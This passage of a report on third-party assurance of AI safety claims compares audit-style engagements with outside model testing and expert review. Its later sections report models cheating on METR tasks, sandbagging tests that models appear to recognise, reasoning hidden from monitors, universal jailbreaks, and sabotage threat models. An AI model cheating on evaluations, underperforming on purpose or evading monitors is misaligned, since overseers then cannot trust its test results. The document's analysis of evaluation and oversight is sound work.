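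The American rules may change again. According to Deloitte's *AICPA Releases Proposal Related to Reporting Sustainability Information* (2026), the AICPA published draft amendments to several standards in March 2026, including the one for agreed-upon procedures. The comment period closed on 30 June. The amendments accompany the AICPA's wider proposal for 2029, so the 2021 rules still apply.

### The case for agreed-upon procedures

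Agreed-upon procedures suit subjects that lack agreed criteria, as many AI safety claims do. Since the 2021 revision, American accountants no longer need suitable criteria for the subject of the procedures. An evaluator who can't give assurance on a promise of "adequate" testing can still report which tests each file records, their dates, and how many hours each took. A regulator could use those facts to work out what "adequate" should mean.

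An agreed-upon procedures engagement can also be cheap. EY describes an examination as more extensive and more expensive, and a developer can limit an agreed-upon procedures engagement to three steps. The saving comes from having few procedures, however, and the PCAOB notes that agreed procedures may be more extensive than those an accountant would choose for another kind of engagement.

A fixed list also limits what the evaluator sees. AI companies worry that reviewers will leak secrets, and *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) cites a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. For the specimen on claim B, the developer would have to show 40 signed forms and a server log, but no model weights or source code.

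A second firm with the same files can check the findings from agreed-upon procedures. This is an advantage over an expert's overall judgement, which a second expert may not share. But members of the public can't repeat the work, and they depend on the developer to give a second firm access to the files.

### The case against

The most serious weakness is that a developer who hires the evaluator can propose steps it knows it will pass. Suppose that ten procedures would be reasonable for claim B and that three of them would turn up a problem. A developer that knows which three can pick from the other seven and be sure of a clean report. If the hospital group picked three of the ten at random, the chance of a clean report would be

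(7/10) × (6/9) × (5/8) ≈ 0.29, or about 29 percent.

A developer with faultless records would get a clean report whoever chose the procedures, but a careless developer could also get one by choosing procedures that miss the faults in its records. When the developer chooses the procedures, a clean report therefore does little to help readers tell the two apart. The evaluator must refuse a list of procedures if it knows that someone chose them to mislead, but it may not know enough about the developer's records to suspect this.

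When customers worried that cryptocurrency exchanges didn't hold enough assets to repay them, some exchanges commissioned "proof of reserves" reports. In PCAOB's *Investor Advisory* (2023), staff warned that where these were agreed-upon procedures, the exchange's management determined the steps. The procedures likely did not cover what the exchange owed or whether it had borrowed the assets for the day of the count, so every finding could be accurate even if the exchange was insolvent. An AI developer could similarly commission a count of signed forms without having anyone check the tests behind them.

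Readers may also mistake a list of findings with no exceptions for approval. In *The Potential Pitfalls of Purported Crypto “Assurance” Work*, the chief accountant of the US Securities and Exchange Commission complained that crypto companies were marketing limited reviews as "audits". Even an accounting firm, Miller Kaplan, tells potential clients that agreed-upon procedures "provide limited assurance", although under the standards they provide none. The required disclaimers help only people who read the report, and most of the public will see at most a developer's announcement that an accounting firm has checked its releases.

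The SEC's chief accountant suggested that firms use their contracts to limit how clients may describe the work. If a client misleads the public anyway, the firm should consider a "noisy withdrawal", publicly dissociating itself from the client. AI evaluators could adopt both measures now.

The better remedy for biased procedures is to let someone other than the developer choose them. A regulator or a large customer could hire the evaluator, or at least agree to the procedures. This is harder when a developer makes a claim to the public, because nobody can consult millions of readers. The AICPA dropped its old rule partly for this reason.

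### Use on AI systems

A web search in December 2026 found no published agreed-upon procedures report on a frontier developer's safety claims either, though restricted ones may exist.

The closest documented practice is New York City's bias audit of hiring software. Employers may not use such software in the city without one, according to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide from the city's consumer and worker protection department. DCI Consulting's *NYC Local Law 144* says that an independent auditor calculates adverse impact ratios every year and the employer publishes the results. An adverse impact ratio compares how often the software selects people from different groups. If it selects 30 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, the ratio for women is 30/50, or 0.6. Anyone with the data can repeat the calculation, so the ratio is a finding in the IAASB's sense, even though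 the city calls the process an audit.

Homewood and colleagues propose that outsiders review whether a frontier AI company follows its own safety framework. One option is to break the framework into separate controls and check whether the company has implemented each one. An evaluator could turn these controls into agreed-upon procedures, although the proposed review goes further and assesses whether the company complies. In the least demanding version, the company publicly discloses only that a review took place. If agreed-upon procedures were disclosed this way, the public would have nothing to judge, because the evaluator gives no conclusion and the findings would stay private.

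## Control reports and management-system certificates

The two documents that AI companies most often show business customers are SOC 2 reports and ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. In a SOC 2 report, an accountant gives an opinion on a company's controls over security and related matters. In an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a certifier declares that an organisation's way of managing AI meets an international standard. Both contain a conclusion, which reports on agreed-upon procedures never do, but it concerns controls or a management system, so a developer could honestly earn both while claims A and B were false.

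### SOC 2 reports

SOC stands for System and Organization Controls. A control is a step a company takes to prevent or catch a problem, such as requiring a manager's approval before anyone gets access to a server. The AICPA publishes the criteria in five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. The company chooses the categories, describes its system and lists its controls. The auditor examines the description and the controls to the level of reasonable assurance.

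A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, often six or twelve months, and lists the auditor's tests and their results. Suppose a company requires that employees lose access to its servers on the day they leave. For a Type 1 report, the auditor considers whether the rule would work if staff followed it. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also checks when access ended for a sample of people who left during the period. If one of them kept access for a week, the auditor lists this as an exception, but may still give a favourable opinion if other controls made up for the lapse.

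### METR's report as a specimen

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, commissioned a Type 1 report on its systems. METR's security matters to developers because METR holds confidential information about unreleased models, sometimes including the fact that they exist. The audit firm Insight Assurance signed the report, titled *System and Organization Controls Report*, on 16 December 2025. A simplified version of its main terms follows.

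| Term | Content |
|---|---|
| Subject | METR's description of the platform on which it runs model evaluations, and the design of the controls in that description |
| Date | 1 August 2025 |
| Criteria | The AICPA's criteria for system descriptions, and its Trust Services Criteria for security only |
| Exclusions | Amazon Web Services (AWS), which hosts the platform; METR's developer sandboxes and non-production accounts |
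| Opinion | The description meets the criteria. The design of the controls is suitable to provide reasonable assurance that METR would meet its commitments, if the controls operated effectively and AWS applied the controls that METR assumes. |

Insight Assurance did not test either of the conditions at the end of its opinion. A Type 1 report does not cover whether METR's staff followed the controls, and the auditor states that it did not evaluate the controls at AWS. METR reviews outside auditors' reports on AWS at least once a year, so a reader who wants a complete account also has to read those reports.

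The auditor uses "reasonable assurance" in two ways. It obtained reasonable assurance that its opinion was right, and its opinion is that the controls would give METR reasonable assurance of meeting its commitments. Those commitments include restricting access, encrypting data and scanning for vulnerabilities. A security breach therefore remains possible even if the auditor is right. The auditor warns that people make mistakes and get around controls, and that controls may become inadequate as conditions change. It signed the opinion four and a half months after the date it had examined.

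The auditor also restricts the report to METR, its current and prospective users and business partners, their advisers, and regulators who understand matters such as the limits of internal control. The report is nevertheless on METR's website. The opinion does not cover the quality of METR's evaluations, and an organisation with effective data controls can still produce inaccurate measurements of a model.

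### Claims A and B in a SOC 2 report

The security criteria contain no threshold like the 1 in 100 that claim A sets for the filter. A developer might list monthly testing of the filter as one of its controls, and a Type 2 auditor could confirm that engineers ran the tests every month. The auditor would not have to send any prohibited requests or conclude anything about the failure rate.

A SOC 2 report could come closer to claim B, that all 40 releases passed the written release check. The security criteria include change management, which covers how a company authorises, tests and approves changes to its systems. If the developer listed the signed release check as a control, a Type 1 auditor would consider whether requiring a signature was a sensible design. That auditor's opinion could be the same whether all 40 releases had passed or none had. A Type 2 auditor would inspect files, perhaps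 10 of the 40, and report any that lacked a signature. This is useful evidence, but the auditor's opinion would still address whether the controls worked well enough to meet the developer's commitments. For a conclusion on all 40 releases, the developer would need a separate assurance engagement on claim B.

The AICPA has proposed changes that would extend these reports' coverage of AI. The draft adds "points of focus", which are matters to consider when applying a criterion, on subjects including model monitoring, prompt manipulation, data poisoning and the management of training data (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). An auditor might therefore ask how a developer guards against prompt manipulation, meaning inputs that trick a model into ignoring its instructions, but the auditor's conclusion would still cover the safeguards, not how often such inputs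 succeed. The new criteria would apply to engagements starting on or after 31 December 2027, with early adoption allowed. The AICPA is also consulting on the criteria for system descriptions (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*).

### ISO/IEC 42001 certificates

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems, in December 2023. An AI management system is the set of policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to govern its AI work. According to the Center for European Policy Analysis, a think tank, companies must assign responsibility, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond to problems. Each company sets its own criteria for which AI risks are acceptable, so a cautious developer and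 a reckless one could both meet the standard if each had a working system for applying its criteria.

Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* describes two stages in the first audit. In Stage 1, the auditors review the documents and the design of the system. In Stage 2, they assess how well it operates. At the developer in claim B, they might read the release policy in Stage 1, then interview the safety lead and examine a few release files in Stage 2.

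Another standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1, sets the general rules for certifiers. Auditors work from samples and must tell the company that this leaves some uncertainty. They record each failure to meet the management-system standard as a nonconformity. The company must correct any major nonconformity before it can be certified, but for a minor one it needs only an acceptable plan for correcting it.

A certificate lasts three years. Auditors return for surveillance visits at least once a year and carry out a fuller audit before renewing the certificate. A surveillance visit need not cover the whole management system, so auditors could go a year without looking at any release file.

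Suppose the developer's filter lets through 5 in 100 prohibited requests, which makes claim A false. The developer could still meet the standard if it had measured the problem, assessed the risk and begun to act on it. Suppose the auditors also find a release that skipped the check, which makes claim B false. They would record a nonconformity, the developer would deal with the cause, and the certifier could then issue a certificate that did not mention the release. The certificate also does not state a level of assurance of the kind accountants use.

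### Who checks the certifiers

Private certifiers, not ISO, inspect companies and issue certificates, and national accreditation bodies check the certifiers. In 2025 ISO and the IEC published ISO/IEC 42006, which adds requirements for certifiers of AI management systems to the general ones in ISO/IEC 17021-1. iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) lists the standard's aims as competence, consistency and reliability, and its subjects as the certifier's structure, resources and processes. The requirements on competence matter because an auditor who knows only information security might not recognise a poor assessment of an AI system's risks.

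Accreditation of ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers is recent and not universal. CEPA reports that the UK's accreditation body accredited its first, the British Standards Institution (BSI), in January 2026. The American firm Linford & Company says in *ISO 42001 AI Management System Certification Services* that it is not yet accredited for this standard and that any certificates it issues under it are unaccredited. Customers should therefore check that a certificate names the accreditation body as well as the certifier.

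### Which frontier developers hold certificates

CEPA says that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and IBM hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, and that those of Amazon, Google and Microsoft cover parts of their AI operations. On its Transparency Hub, updated in July 2026, Anthropic says its certificate covers "our AI management system" and gives no further detail on scope.

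A web search in December 2026 did not find the exact scope of any frontier developer's certificate. Scope matters for safety because a certificate limited to a developer's cloud service might leave out the research teams that train new models, or the models that only its own staff use. A customer should ask for the certificate, which has to identify the activities it covers, and for the list of controls the developer decided to apply.

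### From assured controls to safe behaviour

In accounting, good controls are fairly direct evidence that the final figures are accurate. If one employee records every payment and another compares the records with the bank's, the total is likely to be right. Controls are weaker evidence of safety in AI because developers have no procedure that reliably produces a safe model. A team can follow every step of its training and testing policy and still release a model that helps someone build a weapon, if the tests didn't include the wording that gets the model to help.

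Controls still matter to safety, because someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can run it without the developer's filter. Controls over changes also help a customer decide how long to rely on a test result. If an outside tester finds in March that claim A is true, the customer will want to know in June whether the developer has altered the filter. A Type 2 report on change management could give the customer some confidence that nobody altered it without approval and a record, but the customer would need the test as well.

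Neither document contains a conclusion that a model behaves safely. CEPA calls ISO/IEC 42001 "AI's first global trust mark" but cautions that certification does not guarantee that people cannot misuse Anthropic's Claude or that ChatGPT will always answer accurately. Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier* notes that accountants could in principle give assurance on how an AI system functions as well as on how a company governs it, though the lack of agreed criteria is again an obstacle.

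### AIUC-1: tests of behaviour added to an audit

AIUC-1 is an attempt to supply such criteria for AI agents, which are systems that take actions such as sending emails or running code. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched it in 2025. AIUC-1 has more than 50 controls in six areas: security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. Its certificate covers a particular agent, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 concerns an organisation's management.

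Schellman, an accounting firm that audits against the standard, describes four steps in *What is AIUC-1* (2026). AIUC compares the company's practices with the standard, helps it close the gaps, and runs adversarial tests on the agent. An auditor then examines the evidence and decides whether the agent conforms. The process usually takes four to eight weeks. According to Sensiba (2026), another audit firm, the auditor reviews code, configuration and logs, while AIUC's tests include thousands of adversarial prompts. AIUC repeats its tests every quarter, and the full audit takes place every year.

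These tests produce evidence that a SOC 2 report or an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate need not contain. For claim A, AIUC might send the agent requests like those the filter should block. But the resulting conclusion is that the agent conforms to AIUC-1, so a customer judging claim A would also need to know how many prohibited requests AIUC sent, how it chose them and how many got through. AIUC-1 would add little evidence on claim B, because a certificate for one agent does not cover a developer's 40 releases.

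The tests may also be least thorough for the most serious potential harms. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists controls under which a company must "implement or document" guardrails against cyberattacks and catastrophic misuse. The security specialist Zeltser warns in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that documentation alone can satisfy some of the controls on safety and society. A customer worried about these harms should ask what AIUC tested.

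Zeltser's more serious objection is to AIUC's incentives, because it writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. Zeltser compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on the insurance if they certified bad agents. That gives them a reason to be careful about losses they insure, but much less reason to worry about uninsured agents or harms that a policy excludes. AIUC also helps companies close gaps before it tests them, which accountants would regard as a self-review threat. ISO/IEC 17021-1 forbids certifiers of management systems from consulting on those systems. Schellman says it acts only as an assessor, but this does not make AIUC's own testing independent.

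Certificate holders and sellers give different accounts of what certification shows. When the audit-software company Fieldguide (2026) announced its certificate, AIUC's co-founder said that auditors could now certify agents as "safe to deploy". In *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, BSI promises to help companies demonstrate that their agents are "safe, secure, and reliable enough" for business use. A representative of KPMG, an accounting firm with a certificate for one agent that interviews its staff, told CFO Dive that the certification was evidence of rigour but did not eliminate risks. KPMG's description is the most accurate, since test results may not hold outside the test settings.

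The other certificate holders KPMG names are Fin, Harvey, Cursor and Lovable, which sell AI products to businesses and software developers. A certificate for one of their agents does not cover the underlying model when another company uses that model with different tools and filters.

Accountants may soon have a larger part in the scheme. Bramwell's *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026) reports that the AICPA and AIUC have partnered to certify AI systems and agents. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes the offering as a combination of the existing SOC 2 and AIUC-1 schemes. It is in a pilot phase and, according to the Journal of Accountancy, a full launch is expected in early 2027. The partners present it as a review of business risk, so a frontier developer's customers would still have to check whether it covers harm to the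 wider public.

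## Outside testing of models

Outside testers send a model requests or give it tasks and record what happens, whereas certifiers and auditors work mostly from the developer's records. Testing is the most direct way to check claim A, that a developer's filter lets through fewer than 1 in 100 prohibited requests. It can't check claim B, that all 40 releases passed the written release check, because testers can't tell this from the model's answers.

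### Capability, behaviour and safeguards

Outside tests fall into three groups.

- A capability test measures what a model can do, such as whether it can break into a practice computer network.
- A behaviour test, which specialists call a propensity evaluation, measures what a model tends to do, such as whether it cheats on a task.
- Safeguard red-teaming measures how well the protections around a model hold up against people trying to defeat them.

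Capability tests and red-teaming need different setups. Refusals interfere with capability tests, so testers often ask for a "helpful-only" model, which answers any request, even a harmful one. Red-teamers usually need a model with the safeguards that customers will encounter. Results from one kind of test therefore don't carry over to another. For example, a model could contain a great deal of information about weapons, and claim A could still be true because of a filter.

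Methods for testing behaviour are the least settled. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) covers capability tests, safeguard tests and comparisons between models, but leaves out behaviour tests because researchers don't yet understand how the test setup affects a model's behaviour.

### How a test runs

The developer first gives the tester access, usually through an API, a connection that lets the tester's software send requests to the developer's servers. The tester then has to decide exactly what to measure. *Best Practice*, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, recommends doing this before choosing any tasks. Testers learn little from tasks that every strong model can do. If the tasks are public, the model may also have seen the answers in training,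 which testers call contamination.

For longer tasks, the tester also needs a harness, the software that gives the model tools, tracks its progress and retries failed steps. GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's simulated hacking exercises when the harness condensed the earlier part of a long session so that the model kept the important details. A tester with a simpler harness would have underestimated the model's abilities.

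Elicitation means drawing out a model's full ability by adjusting the prompts, the tools and the amount of computing the model may use. A tester comparing two models may keep these the same for both, while a tester looking for the limit of one model's ability will tune them to that model.

A program can score short answers, but another AI model often grades the long ones. The Network recommends comparing this model's grades with human judgements on a representative sample. For claim A, a grader that ignored partial answers could halve the measured failure rate even if the filter stayed the same.

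OpenAI lists six things a tester should disclose in the final report, as far as security and confidentiality allow. For claim A, the entries might look like this.

| Item | Possible disclosure for claim A |
|---|---|
| Claim | This is a test of safeguards. The claim is that fewer than 1 in 100 prohibited requests get through. |
| Content | 1,000 requests about weapons and cybercrime, which the tester wrote in 12 languages |
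| System | The versions of the model and the filter in use on 3 March, with web search switched off |
| Budget | Up to five attempts per request |
| Elicitation | Testers could reword a request after a refusal but used no custom software. |
| Validity checks | Two people re-marked 200 answers and looked for signs that the model had recognised the test. |

With these details, a reader could tell what a failure rate of 0.7 percent refers to. But none of the six items is a conclusion, so a tester could follow the whole list without saying whether claim A holds.

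### Why developers invite testers

In *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes three functions of outside assessment: confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

In confirmation, outsiders check the developer's work by repeating its tests or reviewing its methods and reasoning. They seldom repeat everything, and concentrate on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. Repeating tests can expose coding mistakes or scores that shift with small changes in wording. In robustness work, outsiders apply their own methods, including attacks on the safeguards.

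In supplementation, outsiders provide the developer with expertise or extra staff. For example, a biologist who designs a test for the developer is doing part of the developer's job. If the same biologist later vouched for the results, they would be reviewing their own work, which accountants call a self-review threat.

OpenAI divides its own outside assessments differently, into independent evaluations, methodology reviews and probing by subject-matter experts, and treats red-teaming as a separate activity. Independent evaluations correspond to the Forum's robustness work, and methodology reviews correspond to confirmation. Expert probing is harder to match to one of the Forum's categories. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, biology experts tried their own scenarios on a helpful-only model, then scored how useful its guidance would be to someone like themselves and to a novice. The novice scores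 are informed estimates, because the experts did not observe novices using the model.

### One failure and 299 clean trials

If a red-teamer can reproducibly get a prohibited answer past the filter, the filter can be beaten, however many other requests it blocks. One such failure doesn't refute claim A, which allows for some failures. A "universal jailbreak", one attack pattern that works across many requests, is more damaging because anyone who has it may get through nearly every time. It refutes claim A if the criteria cover requests from people who use the jailbreak, but the claim could survive if they cover only ordinary prohibited requests.

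Clean results are harder to interpret. Suppose a tester draws requests at random from a large pool and the filter blocks every one. If the true failure rate were 1 in 100, the chance of 299 blocks in a row would be

0.99^299 ≈ 0.05, or about 5 percent.

If a filter blocks every request in 299 trials, the result supports a failure rate below 1 percent with 95 percent confidence, because a filter with a failure rate of 1 percent or more would pass this test no more than about 5 percent of the time. If one request gets through, the tester needs 473 trials for the same confidence. To support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, the tester needs 2,995 trials with no failures.

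The calculation applies only to requests like those in the pool, and attackers don't choose their requests at random. Suppose 1 in 10,000 requests in the pool has a wording that always defeats the filter. A sample of 299 has about a 3 percent chance of including one. An attacker who discovers the wording will use it in every request, and all of those requests will get past the filter.

Red-teaming comes closer to what a determined attacker would do, but nobody can convert a result such as "forty hours without success" into a failure rate, because the outcome depends on the testers' skill. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that even expert teams might miss new attacks, and that the most dangerous ones may be found only after release.

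### Government tests of ChatGPT Agent

In 2025 two government bodies tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses websites and software on a person's behalf. One was America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the other was Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the results.

CAISI found two previously unknown vulnerabilities. Under certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have controlled the computer systems available to the agent in that session and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI at first thought other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but after further analysis it built an exploit that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

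UK AISI looked for universal jailbreaks of the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. It filed more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and OpenAI changed its products, enforcement and filters in response. OpenAI had given the testers unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, helpful-only models and the written reasoning of its monitoring software, and had switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. Real attackers have none of these advantages, so some of the failures would have been much harder for them to find.

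CAISI reported only findings. UK AISI went a little further and judged that the safeguards had become substantially stronger during the work, but safeguards can improve a great deal and still be inadequate. UK AISI says such work is meant to inform governments about AI's risks and help developers strengthen security, neither of which requires a verdict on a safety claim.

### Model reports from 2026

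UK AISI later tested GPT-5.5's safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. According to OpenAI, the institute's experts found a universal jailbreak that worked across the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied, including in long sessions where the model acted as an agent. OpenAI's account includes no conclusion from the institute on overall risk. The result depends little on OpenAI's word, because the testers saw the safeguards fail. But OpenAI chose the requests, so the result doesn't show how well the jailbreak would work on other subjects.

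The two most recent entries on METR's list of model evaluations are OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026).

METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model is expected to complete half the time. The model cheated at a higher rate than any public model METR had tested with the same harness, for instance by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating attempts.

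| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Outside the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably |

METR considered none of these figures robust, but it still assessed the risk. It did not believe that the model would enable fully automated AI research, or that it met the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this view on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, so the conclusion rests more on the developer's figures and extrapolation than on METR's own measurement. METR had been in a stronger position seven months earlier, when it estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's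 GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes, and called the model a low-risk incremental improvement.

METR's conclusion on GPT-5.6 Sol, which concerns the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement, is also weaker than the developer's. OpenAI's safety report, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), puts the model below "High", a lower threshold. METR's conclusion therefore doesn't provide outside support for OpenAI's claim.

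METR (2026) tried to assess whether Claude Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR had API access for 10 business days and used five tasks. It did not try to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies or to assess the model's alignment, meaning whether its aims and conduct are what its developers intend. API tests can't establish how fast Anthropic's research was already moving, so any answer depends heavily on what the company discloses.

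Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) concludes that the model remains far from substituting for the company's researchers. It also says that internal measures show no sustained doubling of the pace of development due to AI, and that external testing was consistent with this determination. "Consistent with" is accurate, since METR's test found nothing to contradict the company, but readers could easily think METR had confirmed the determination.

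Outside evaluators sometimes rely on the developer even to compare their results with its own. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that in one METR evaluation from 2025, OpenAI attested that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. An accountant would treat this attestation as a written representation.

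The developers also had some control over the text. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary on Claude Opus 5.5 before METR signed off on it. OpenAI had to approve the report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that depended on non-public information. METR warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight. It accepts no payment for this work, though developers give it free access to their models.

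A tester can avoid these terms by waiting until a model is on sale. METR did this with several Chinese models in 2025, without the companies' involvement. But customers may already be using the model when the results appear.

### Access levels

Charnock and colleagues divide access into three parts: what the tester can do with the model, what the developer reveals about it, and how long the tester has. They combine these into three access levels, which describe what a developer provides. The AI Assurance Levels instead grade confidence in a conclusion.

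| Level | Use of the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Send requests and read the answers and written reasoning; try versions with fewer safeguards | The main topics in the training data; the developer's brief statements about its own test results | At least 20 business days |
| AL2, "grey-box" | Also retrain the model on the tester's data, and see the probability it gives each possible next word | Also a detailed description of how the developer ran its tests | At least 20 business days |
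| AL3, "white-box" | Also examine and alter the model's internal calculations | Also full internal test reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days |

For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had black-box access through an API to the final model, a version that OpenAI called "railfree", and the model's unedited reasoning. Even the lowest assurance level requires at least 20 business days for testing, a minimum taken from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Outside testers had 10 business days with Claude Opus 5.5. Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for deception, and UK AISI each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

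Deeper access matters most when a tester finds nothing. No tester can send every possible request, so testing might miss a behaviour that only an unusual input triggers. A tester who can retrain the model may bring out an ability it doesn't normally display, and one who can see its internal calculations can search there as well. White-box methods like these have exposed harmful behaviour in models that anyone can download. But according to Charnock and colleagues, as of January 2026 outside evaluators had not tried them on the leading companies' closed models.

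Developers have reasons to limit testers' access. Grey-box access may let a tester work out details of a model's design, and a leaked list of weaknesses would help attackers. Charnock and colleagues think that companies can manage these risks by keeping the model on their own servers, and that AL2 is within reach now. That seems plausible for retraining, which some companies have already offered to outsiders. But more access has limited use without more time, because a tester with one week can't read hundreds of pages of internal results or build new tests around them.

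### Weak elicitation

Even with good access, a tester may not find everything a model can do. In a UK AISI test on simulated computer networks, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) improved performance by up to 59 percent. Performance was still rising at the highest budget, so an attacker with more money might get further. OpenAI accepts that such a score is only a lower bound, and a lower bound can't show that a model is unable to do something.

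A low success rate can also be misleading. If an attack works on 5 percent of attempts and each attempt costs $10, a success costs $200 on average, so OpenAI wants testers to consider the cost per success as well as the rate.

Developers face the same problem in their own tests. In February 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that it had under-elicited Claude Opus 4.6 in a test of whether the model could choose strategically when to take harmful actions. The commentator thezvi argues in *Claude Opus 4.6* that assuming future models have this ability would be safer, since a model with it would have an incentive to fail the test.

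### Models that recognise tests

Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, by leading the model to believe that high scores might cause its developer to block its release or remove some of its abilities. The model still answered almost every question correctly, which is reassuring. But in 52 percent of these samples, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs in the model's reasoning that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none in a version of the test without the threat.

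This result could mean that the model has no tendency to sandbag, or that it recognised the test and behaved as it thought the testers wanted. More questions of the same kind wouldn't show which is true. The calculation from 299 clean trials doesn't help either, because it assumes the model behaves the same way in and out of the test.

Reading a model's reasoning can reveal sandbagging only if the model writes down what it is doing. Anthropic used an AI grader to look for sandbagging and refusals in 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic thought a model was unlikely to sandbag without ever mentioning it. thezvi reasonably doubts that this will remain true of more capable models, since a model that can hide its abilities may also be able to hide its reasoning.

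METR regards GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating as a good sign about OpenAI's ability to catch worse problems, because the company detected the misbehaviour and reported it. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might become more concerned, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. METR says that a traditional test before release can't determine whether this has happened, as the evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

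The capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as models improve, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR update on public models from November.

### Changes after the test

Developers often keep working on a model while outsiders test it. Charnock and colleagues warn that the model may change significantly during a test of 20 business days, so that the version on sale differs from the one tested. A longer test is more thorough but increases this risk.

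Safeguards can change even faster. CAISI's success rate of about 50 percent applies to the product before OpenAI repaired it, one business day after hearing of the problem.

For claim A, the tester could record the exact versions of the model and the filter, and repeat the 299 trials whenever either changes. The repeat should use newly drawn requests, in case the developer has trained the filter on the original 299.

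## Expert review of a developer's own risk report

Claims A and B are narrow, as one concerns a filter and the other a release check. Developers also make much broader claims, for example that there is very little risk of a model causing a catastrophe. An evaluator can't test such a claim directly or look it up in a file. Instead, the developer writes a risk report, which argues that the risk is at a stated level and presents the evidence. An outside expert then reads the report, asks questions, sees some material that the public does not, and concludes whether the stated level is right. The expert usually doesn't state a level of assurance for that conclusion.

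### METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 report

In October 2025, Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, put the risk at "very low, but not fully negligible". By sabotage they meant a model acting on its own, against its developer's intentions, in a way that contributes substantially to a later catastrophe. Their argument rested on three general claims:

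- the models were unreliable at long, complex tasks;
- they could not reliably hide their reasoning during such tasks;
- they were unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one conversation to the next.

The report also went through nine ways in which sabotage might happen, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors.

Anthropic asked METR to review the report, and the work took about ten weeks. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers saw the full text, including passages that Anthropic cut from the public version. They also saw a draft review by Anthropic staff, sample data from alignment tests, and the evidence behind an earlier decision that Opus 4 was below one of the company's danger thresholds.

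METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm or deny. One was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a dangerous capability. In accounting, such answers are called written representations. To check them, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. It managed to interview only one before publication, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

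METR also asked for more detail on five points, including these four.

| Question | Anthropic's response | How far METR could check |
|---|---|---|
| How accurate is the software that monitors the models? | It supplied evidence. | METR considered testing the software on its own data, but decided after talking to Anthropic's researchers that this would probably reveal little. |
| How much more effective computing power went into Opus 4 than into earlier models? | It supplied estimates and some of the method. | METR could not directly verify the estimates. |
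| Did training put pressure on the models' written reasoning, which could make it less trustworthy? | It first said the pressure was negligible, then investigated and found that this might be wrong. | METR's question led to the correction, and Anthropic revised its report. |
| Had any employee blown the whistle? | It said it had received no reports of breaches of its safety policy related to sabotage. | METR describes no separate check. |

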